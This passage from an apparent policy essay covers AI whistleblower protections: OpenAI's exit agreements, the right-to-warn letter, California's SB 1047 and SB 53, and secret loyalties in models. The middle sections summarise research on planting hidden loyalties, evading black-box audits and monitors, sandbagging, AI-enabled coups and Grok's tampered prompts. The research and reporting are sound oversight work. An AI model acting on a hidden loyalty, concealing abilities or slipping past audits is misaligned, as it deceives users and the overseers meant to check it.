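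The power over tender offers was harder to challenge than the power to cancel units, because OpenAI could have excluded someone from an offer without winning a case against them or even accusing them of a breach. OpenAI has said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which may well be true, but it had little reason to cancel the units of people who had signed and said nothing.

### One refusal and the company's reversal

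Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of intellectual work. He refused to sign the release, putting equity worth nearly $2 million at risk.

Kokotajlo could speak about his choice because he had not signed the exit agreement, so its secrecy clause did not bind him. The arrangement had depended on everybody signing. With Kokotajlo as a named source, Piper could report that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing. If OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled vested equity is accurate, he kept his units in the end, though he could not have known that when he refused.

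After Piper's article appeared on May 17, OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this changed the policy as they had understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality". The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on social media. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

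The documents that Vox published on May 22 made it harder to believe Altman's statement that he had not known about the provision. He had signed the Aestas agreement, which contains it, on April 10, 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon's signature was on a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release or lose the units.

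Altman's signature shows that he formally approved the power to cancel equity a year before he denied knowing about it. It does not prove that he knew, because chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading them closely. In a sworn declaration in 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the declaration to support a brief that 12 former employees wanted to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge refused to accept the brief, partly because it contained factual assertions, and did not decide whether Altman had lied.

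OpenAI released its former staff from their nondisparagement clauses in stages. On May 22 it promised to remove the clauses from its standard papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the promise not to disparage was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as freeing "a majority" of past employees. The next day, OpenAI told them that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. By July 31 it had told senators that the nondisparagement terms were void for all current and former employees, according to an August letter to Altman from two Democratic members of Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

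These messages left some doubts. One former employee later wrote online that OpenAI had released him from the nondisparagement clause, but that he still felt bound not to admit the clause had existed, so he asked human resources for permission before saying anything. OpenAI also told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price "regardless of where they work". That addressed people who join competitors, but not people who refuse to sign or who criticise the company. In July a group of senators asked OpenAI to remove any remaining terms that it could use to penalise critics, including control over these sales.

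### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to SEC chair Gary Gensler about a formal complaint they had recently filed against OpenAI. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had received a copy from whistleblowers, then shared it with reporters, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

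Warren and Trahan's letter quotes the four main allegations. The first is that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The other three are that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep unlawful agreements secret, and give up the financial awards that Congress created to encourage reporting.

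The published release supports the allegation about awards, since it contains such a waiver. It supports the other allegations less well, because the same paragraph lets the employee give information to any federal agency. But the complaint also covered the contracts that people signed when they were hired, which may have had no such exception. The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to act even though OpenAI was already changing its contracts, so that other AI companies would take notice. The SEC had set a precedent in 2015, when it penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, over a confidentiality statement that KBR had agreed to rewrite.

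OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company had "made important changes to our departure process" to remove nondisparagement terms, according to Whistleblower Network News. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had asked OpenAI since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, whether the company had agreed, and how many SEC investigations it had faced.

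A lawyer for the whistleblowers told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not confirm an investigation. The SEC has taken no publicly known action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency rarely announces opening or dropping an investigation, so the lack of public action does not clear the company.

A penalty might not have changed much anyway. Foot Locker's 2026 fine over its award waiver came to about $1,000 per agreement, and the law firm bulletin *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that this was much less than many earlier penalties for similar terms. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024. Press coverage and angry employees had made it change the contracts before the SEC received the July letter.

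### What the signatories asked for

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated June 4, 2024, is an open letter to companies that develop advanced AI. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed by name. The four signatories then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

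The right-to-warn letter argues that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. Until governments can oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be causing the problem. The signatories argue that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them "are not yet regulated".

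The right-to-warn letter's claim that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity was broadly right about the law in 2024, as the example of loyalty retraining shows. The claim was slightly simplified, since some laws protect warnings about lawful dangers. But in June 2024 no American agency was responsible for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release, so an employee with a safety concern and no crime to report had no obvious authority to contact.

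The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former employees take their concerns to the public as well as to those three recipients, provided they protect trade secrets.
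4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle is the most radical. Employees should "retain their freedom" to tell the public directly until an adequate anonymous process exists. As a concession, they should use that process before going public once it is in place, which gives a company a reason to build it quickly.

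### Objections

A company's trade secrets often affect public safety. Details of how a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests could help someone else train the refusals away, so an employee who publishes them out of concern for safety could increase the danger. The employee may also be wrong about the risk, and they cannot take the details back once they are public.

The signatories could reply that their letter protects trade secrets in everyday criticism and that they agreed nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. But they did not define when a process has "failed". If a board investigates for three months and concludes in good faith that the employee was mistaken, it is unclear from the letter whether the employee may then publish. The letter also sets no limit on what they may publish. A narrower rule could have let employees reveal that a risk exists,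 and who decided to accept it, without revealing the technical method. That would be enough for loyalty retraining, where the public needs to know only whom the model serves.

The principles might also damage trust inside the laboratories. Safety researchers are useful partly because engineers tell them about problems early and candidly. If engineers think a safety researcher may one day publish their conversations, they may stop inviting that person to meetings or stop writing down their doubts. The company would then become worse at finding its own mistakes, and fewer people would know enough to blow the whistle.

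The size of this effect is hard to estimate. It would probably do real harm in disputes over questions such as whether a team tested a product for long enough, where reasonable colleagues disagree and must keep working together. It matters far less when executives are already hiding something from the safety staff, as in the company case, because little candour is left to protect. The secret exit terms had also damaged trust. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI when staff learned of them.

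The letter also covers risks ranging from inequality and misinformation to human extinction, so almost any complaint about an AI product would fit. Whistleblower statutes usually deal with such breadth by requiring a reasonable belief. The letter contains no such test, so a company adopting its principles would have had to write one.

*What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a response to the letter in the technology newsletter Platformer, made a different criticism, that the signatories gave few details of what they had seen. Readers had to take their word that something was badly wrong. The criticism is partly fair, since OpenAI had released most former staff from nondisparagement terms 12 days earlier. But that release only allowed them to voice opinions. They still had a separate duty to protect confidential information, which would usually cover specific evidence about a model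 or a safety test, so the people who could give the most detail still faced the most risk in doing so.

### What the companies adopted

No company is known to have accepted all four principles. OpenAI had met much of the first one before the letter appeared by dropping the nondisparagement clause and promising not to cancel vested equity. It already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it said it had introduced in March 2024. The Decoder, an AI news site, mentioned the hotline in its report on the letter, along with a new Safety and Security Committee that included Altman.

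In its July 31 reply to the senators, OpenAI added that its employee handbook prohibited retaliation and stated that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local government agency. This went beyond the statutes of the time in one respect, because a company can choose to have its handbook protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. They also asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many of these had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it.

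The signatories had asked for much more than a company hotline. They wanted a route to regulators and to an independent organisation, with anonymity that employees could verify for themselves. OpenAI's changes did not include the independent organisation or any promise to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information. That October, Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use nondisparagement terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind is not known to have changed its agreements in response to the letter.

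### The company case under the four principles

If the company engineer's employer had adopted all four principles before the two executives approved the secret training run, the engineer could resign, keep the vested equity, and tell a journalist that the model is biased towards the man who runs the company, citing only answers that any user can reproduce. The company might object that the principles don't cover bias towards one person, but the letter mentions manipulation, and a model that quietly steers its users' opinion of a powerful man is a fairly clear instance of it.

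The reporting channels would also improve. The board could hear about the run without the report passing through the executives who had approved it. This would help less if the chief executive sat on the board or had chosen most of its members, and the independent organisation would then matter more. Its experts could read the training records, compare the two versions of the model, and judge whether the engineer had understood them correctly. Anonymity would still give the engineer little protection if only a handful of people had opened those records.

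The principle on public disclosure would change the most. If the board and the independent organisation did nothing about the report, the engineer could publish the evidence of who approved the run, and the company would have promised not to retaliate. The Boeing auditors had no such promise when they went to a newspaper. The engineer would also no longer need to find a statute that the retraining violated, which was the main obstacle under California and federal law.

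All of this depends on the company keeping its word, and in the company case executives have secretly broken a published promise. The people who allowed the model to favour the chief executive would also decide whether to honour the commitment not to retaliate. A dismissed engineer could argue in court that the commitment had become part of the employment contract, but the company would reply that it was a statement of aims, or that the engineer had published too much or too soon. A statute would give that decision to someone outside the company. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have been a step in that direction.

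The principles also would not have stopped an employer from giving a different reason for a dismissal. An employer could easily cite a breach of confidentiality, because almost any useful evidence about a model is confidential. Huo (2026) reports such a dispute in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Three former employees say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The company engineer could face the same accusation for opening training records and perhaps showing them to outsiders.

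The contractor case would hardly change. An AI company can promise not to enforce its own confidentiality rules, but it cannot waive the government's, so an engineer who published the classified work order would still face prosecution.

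## Secret loyalties become a named risk, 2025

The right-to-warn letter listed dangers from misinformation to human extinction but did not mention a model that secretly serves one person. Ten months later, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described that danger at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They compare a secretly loyal model to a spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Such models are one of three ways they think AI could let a handful of people seize a country. The other two are AI workers that openly obey a single leader, and exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

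### Why a few people might be enough

Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or talk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing those people. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation could then pass the loyalty on, until loyal models were running in ministries and in the army. They consider company executives more likely culprits than government officials, senior employees or foreign powers.

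According to the paper, putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been "very difficult" in April 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover. The paper predicted that this would change once AI systems did most AI research. That condition is closer now that agents write most of Anthropic's code, although people there still make the important decisions.

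The paper discusses whistleblowing only briefly, recommending secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation as a "failsafe" for when other kinds of transparency break down. These measures would achieve nothing in the worst scenario, in which only the chief executive knows about the loyalty and there is nobody to report it. Some of the paper's other recommendations may matter more to whistleblowers, because they would create witnesses. It calls for several people to review all the code used in developing a model, and for different human teams to control different stages of the work even after AI could do all of it. Under those rules, an executive would have to recruit accomplices or break procedure in an obvious way, which employees could notice and report.

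The paper also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A human would still have to receive the alert, and an employee who passed it on would face the same legal questions as any other whistleblower.

Forethought's coups paper notes that some actions that make a coup easier, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be technically illegal. A company engineer who discovers one could therefore be right about every fact and still have no violation to report.

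### Doubts about the threat

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which takes the risk seriously, sets out what would have to go right for someone trying to make a model secretly loyal. The model must acquire the intended loyalty, conceal it, and be both capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Training can have unintended effects. In one experiment, models trained on insecure computer code began endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans. A model trained to lean slightly towards North Korea's leader might likewise favour dictators in general, which users would notice. Later training might also erase the loyalty. However, the essay argues that side effects probably won't be much of an obstacle, because in two experiments the loyalties stayed within their intended limits.

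The paper's better reasons for optimism are the advantages defenders have. Rival companies' models are unlikely to share a hidden loyalty, so a customer could use them to check each other's work. The list of likely beneficiaries is also short, with perhaps 25 high-priority names among senior officials and AI executives. And anyone who wants to create a hidden loyalty probably has to ask an AI system for it in ordinary language, which leaves a message that somebody could find.

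These defences have weaknesses. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equal rival to check its models. The coups paper warns that chief executives could demand unmonitored access to their company's AI, citing productivity or legal liability. Employees might then be barred from seeing the incriminating message.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from the hidden goals that researchers have worried about for years, on the grounds that a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives defenders something definite to look for. The difference matters even more for whistleblowers. Unlike a goal that emerges by accident, a secret loyalty exists because somebody wanted it, and other people may have seen the request.

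An engineer who reports a disloyal colleague may also have a clearer crime to point to than one who reports an executive. Banerjee and Aarne include insiders in their table of possible attackers, with motives such as ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance, and list criminal prosecution as the consequence of getting caught. That fits a rogue employee who tampers with the company's systems. The two executives in the company case had authority over the systems they changed, so a charge of unauthorised access would be much harder to bring.

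### Audits that looked for a planted objective

An employee who has seen no orders or records can only study how the model behaves. Researchers have tested how much this reveals by training hidden behaviours into models and asking others to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in one such exercise. *Conflict of Interest*, an essay by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman for the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the unsuccessful team could only question the model, while the others also had its weights and training data.

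The experiment closest to loyalty retraining is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). Lamerton and Roger trained three fairly small models to behave normally except with certain users, whom the models encouraged to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician. Auditors could question the models but not look inside them. The auditors did no better when told that a secret loyalty might exist or which circumstances triggered it, and a little better when told the politician's name. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data was more useful, although it had only a few suspicious examples to judge.

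Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model repeatedly and could make ten guesses each time, which is a generous test. The agent's average scores also include behaviours as conspicuous as constant flattery, so they don't show how often it would find a political loyalty.

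False accusations are a risk too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four researchers five models. Two concealed their real abilities, and the other three had only harmless quirks, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the team had wrongly accused all three harmless models and missed one of the other two.

| Audit | What the auditors had | Result |
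|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Questions only, no suspect named | Found nothing |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questions only, politician named | 10–17% success with direct questions, 0–13% with other methods |
| Lamerton and Roger | Samples of the training data | Between 1 in 3 and 5 in 7 of the examples rated most suspicious came from the loyalty training |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% success |
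| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best extra tool | 58% success |
| Taylor and colleagues | Questions and a view of the model's internal activity | 1 of 5 models judged correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to retrain the models, and 80 more hours | 2 of 5 models judged correctly |

A real secret loyalty could be harder to find than these. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by short, narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that develop more diffusely. Lamerton and Roger expect that someone with more resources could produce a more reliable loyalty, and that carefully chosen training data might get past a monitor.

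A model's own statements are poor evidence for or against a secret loyalty. In the AuditBench tests, a technique intended to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have. When Lamerton and Roger's auditors knew the politician and the circumstances and steered conversations toward them, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of the audits even without any loyalty training. An engineer who asked leading questions could therefore sincerely report a loyalty that did not exist.

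Unlike most of these auditors, the company engineer can compare the model with an earlier version. If the released version protects the chief executive and the earlier one doesn't, a general tendency to be polite about famous people can't explain the difference.

### Grok in 2025

The nearest public cases concern Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on his social network X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change.

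On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one user that day was a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. eWeek reported that Grok answered no when someone asked whether it had been programmed to discuss the subject. xAI then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

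xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for changes to Grok's prompts, and it promised additional checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company did not reveal what had happened to the staff responsible. xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

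Two more episodes followed in July. Grok praised Hitler in public replies after xAI added an instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and the company removed the instruction within days, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Users then noticed that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts xAI's explanation that this behaviour was unintended and arose because the model had information about who made it.

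Users saw the effects of all four episodes for themselves. No xAI employee is known to have reported any of them publicly beforehand.

None of these cases amounts to loyalty retraining. Three of them involved the system prompt, which a company can rewrite in minutes without retraining the model, and which users can sometimes get the model to reveal. The effects were also crude enough for ordinary users to spot. Grok 4's searches come closest to the company case, because they favoured the owner's views and apparently came from the model itself. But if xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended this, so it was not a secret loyalty.

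Outsiders could not check whether xAI's explanations were true. An employee with access to the change records could have seen whose account made the May edit and whether a manager had approved it. If those records had contradicted the company's statement, the employee would have had evidence that no user could find, and possibly a case that the company had deceived its customers. Publishing the prompts makes tampering with them easier to catch, but it would not expose a change made through training.

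### What an insider could show

A written instruction is usually the best evidence, because it can show both what was intended and who would benefit. If an executive writes that the model should protect his interests without telling users, the message is clear even to someone without technical training. The official in the government case has received such an instruction, and the contractor has seen one in the work order. Many instructions would be less clear. A request to make the model "less hostile" to the founder could be an attempt to correct a real bias against him, so the engineer would need to know what the team did in response. If the order was spoken, a dated note of what was said and who was present is better evidence than a later recollection.

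Change records can show who altered a model, when, and with whose approval. The coups paper recommends computing a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and storing copies in several places. If the released model's fingerprint did not match, somebody must have changed the weights. But a mismatch or a skipped review doesn't show why they were changed, and the reason might be an urgent repair. Some companies may also keep few records. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that detailed logs are a legal risk because a court can order a company to hand them over.

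Training data is better evidence of purpose. Thousands of examples in which a model steers users away from criticism of the chief executive are hard to explain as a repair. They could still be part of legitimate research, since Lamerton and Roger had to train disloyal models to test ways of catching them. The engineer would therefore need evidence that a model trained on this data had reached the public. The company could still be at fault if the data looked unremarkable, because *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which models picked up hidden traits from harmless-looking examples.

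Test results are the weakest of these on their own, but the easiest for someone else to check. They become much more persuasive if the engineer asks both versions of the model the same questions many times and includes questions about other companies' executives.

The company engineer has test results and a record that two executives approved an extra run outside the normal review. Together these are strong evidence that someone changed the model improperly and that the change benefits the chief executive. They are weaker evidence that he or anyone else intended that result, since the engineer has not seen an order and may not have seen the data.

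### Reasonable belief and a recipient who can test

A law that protected only employees who could prove a secret loyalty would exclude almost everyone who reported one. A reasonable-belief standard is easier to meet. Courts applying it to fraud reports generally consider whether a person with the same training and experience could have held the employee's belief. Taylor and colleagues' auditors might well have met that standard even when their accusations were wrong, because they were experts who had worked carefully and had grounds for suspicion. A safety engineer who relied on an afternoon of leading questions might not, since someone with that training should know to run a comparison.

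Protecting employees who make honest mistakes means that some executives will face false accusations. These do less harm if the employee reports in confidence to someone who can test the model before anyone goes public. That person would need the power to demand both versions of the model and the training data. The whistleblower can make testing much easier by identifying the version, the date of the training run and the suspected beneficiary. Lamerton and Roger calculate that testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstances would cost too much, so auditors have to decide whom to suspect first.

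Few authorities that receive whistleblower reports can run such tests. The SEC can demand a company's documents, but its expertise is in finance. Dillingham and colleagues identify the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the National Security Agency and agencies' own testing teams as the bodies positioned to evaluate advanced models, and argue that they have every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer. The company engineer could therefore report to a body able to test the model, and California's general statute protects reports to government agencies if the employee has reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

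The official in the government case could not rely on the same bodies, because all of them belong to the executive branch. Dillingham and colleagues argue that these bodies have no comparable incentive to look for secret loyalties to their own leaders. AI companies also have reasons to please the executive branch, which awards them contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

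They propose a technical team under Congress with legal authority to test the models that government uses. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to audit commercial models, since many officials use the same versions as the public. Those researchers could not examine the model in the contractor case, because only the agency and its contractor can access the altered version.

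## California's SB 53

In August 2024, less than three months after the right-to-warn letter, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against disasters, and its section on whistleblowers would have given AI employees some of what the letter's signatories wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. Its whistleblower rules took effect on January 1, 2026.

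### The whistleblower terms of SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a developer from punishing an employee for telling the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that it had broken the bill's safety rules. It would also have protected an employee who warned them that a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the developer had complied with every law. The bill counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing these risks.

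Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. A final category covered other grave harms to public safety and security that were comparably severe. This category would probably have included a violent coup, and an employee could have argued that it included a bloodless one, though that is more doubtful.

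SB 1047 also came close to covering secretly removed safeguards. It would have required developers to protect their models against "unsafe post-training modifications", and it expressly defined modifications to include removing safeguards against hazardous misuse. If an executive had ordered such a removal, an employee who witnessed the order could have reported a suspected breach of that requirement.

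However, the bill prohibited retaliation only for reports to the two state officials. An employee who told a manager would have had to rely on Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, for protection.

Newsom's veto message dealt with other matters. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener has said he based SB 53 on its recommendations.

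### How the drafts of SB 53 changed

SB 53 began as a whistleblower bill. Its March 27, 2025 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), otherwise covered only a public computing cluster for researchers. It protected the same people as SB 1047 and also let them report to federal authorities. The Senate passed the bill in May, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that would also require the largest AI companies to disclose how they manage safety. The July draft extended the whistleblower terms to outside firms that assess a developer's risks and to those firms' staff, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

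Amendments in early September narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections. An analysis for the California Legislature of the September 2 version still described protection for "employees and contractors". By September 5 the bill no longer covered contractors, and it no longer protected most employees who reported a danger that broke no law.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
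|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | The same | All employees, plus outside risk-assessment firms and their staff | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Harm required | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or something comparably grave | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The same, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident |
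| Crimes by a model that count | Any in the Penal Code that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same | Extortion, theft, and any serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |
| Human involvement in those crimes | Limited | Limited | Limited | No meaningful oversight |
| Lawful federal activity excluded | No | No | No | Yes |

One change between the July draft and the final law helped whistleblowers by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. The other changes mostly hurt them. The shorter list of crimes matters particularly for a seizure of power, in which a plotter might well use AI to round up judges and legislators. Kidnapping is a serious felony in California, so it would have counted under the July draft, but it is not among the four crimes in the final law.

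The Assembly sent the rewritten bill back to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on September 11. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's official analysis for that hearing, *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers had also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the safety rules from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly then passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29.

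It is still unclear who asked for the changes to the whistleblower terms. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. His newspaper, the San Francisco Public Press, later requested the legislature's records and received only letters that companies and other organisations had sent to committees. Wiener told the paper that he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm that insiders could do by revealing proprietary information.

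### Who is covered, and for what danger

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two main parts. One, in the Business and Professions Code, requires AI companies to publish and follow safety plans. The other adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code to protect employees who report on those companies.

The rules apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) that computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has additional duties.

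A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of such an incident, which has four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this causes death, injury or damage to property;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
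- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A court could read "responsible" broadly or narrowly. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), suggests that it could include everyone who works on information security, because they guard the weights. The word could also cover only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. The company engineer, whose job is to assess serious risks, should qualify on either reading. A colleague who prepares training data might not, although that person could be the first to see thousands of examples praising the chief executive.

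A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

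Section 1107.2 adds that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so an employee cannot count investors' expected losses from a scandal toward the billion-dollar threshold. The clause limits which harms count as catastrophic. The San Francisco Public Press incorrectly described it as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

### Recipients, contracts and remedies

Section 1107.1 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for two kinds of report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

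SB 53 lists who may receive a covered employee's report: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Journalists are not on the list. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the country's. It clearly means California's, because SB 53 also requires the attorney general to send California's legislature an annual summary of these reports. The question about Congress is more serious because the law does not define a federal authority.

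Employees could also go unprotected if they send a warning to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is not among the recipients listed in Section 1107.1. They might choose this office because SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to it and allows members of the public to do the same. A report to the office about a violation of law should be protected under Section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. A report about a danger that breaks no law might have no protection.

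SB 53 bans any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, and any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by Section 1102.5. OpenAI's old exit agreement already allowed reports to government agencies, so its worst feature, the lifelong ban on public criticism, could have survived SB 53. The law does not mention equity, but a company that cancelled a covered employee's shares because of a report to the attorney general would have difficulty showing that this was not retaliation.

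Section 1107.1 also lacks the trade-secret exception that weakens Section 1102.5. If the company engineer gave the attorney general the training records, the company could not argue that the statute no longer applied just because the records were confidential. The law instead reduces the risk to the company by exempting these reports from public-records requests and requiring the attorney general to "strongly consider" trade secrets before sharing the reports with anyone else.

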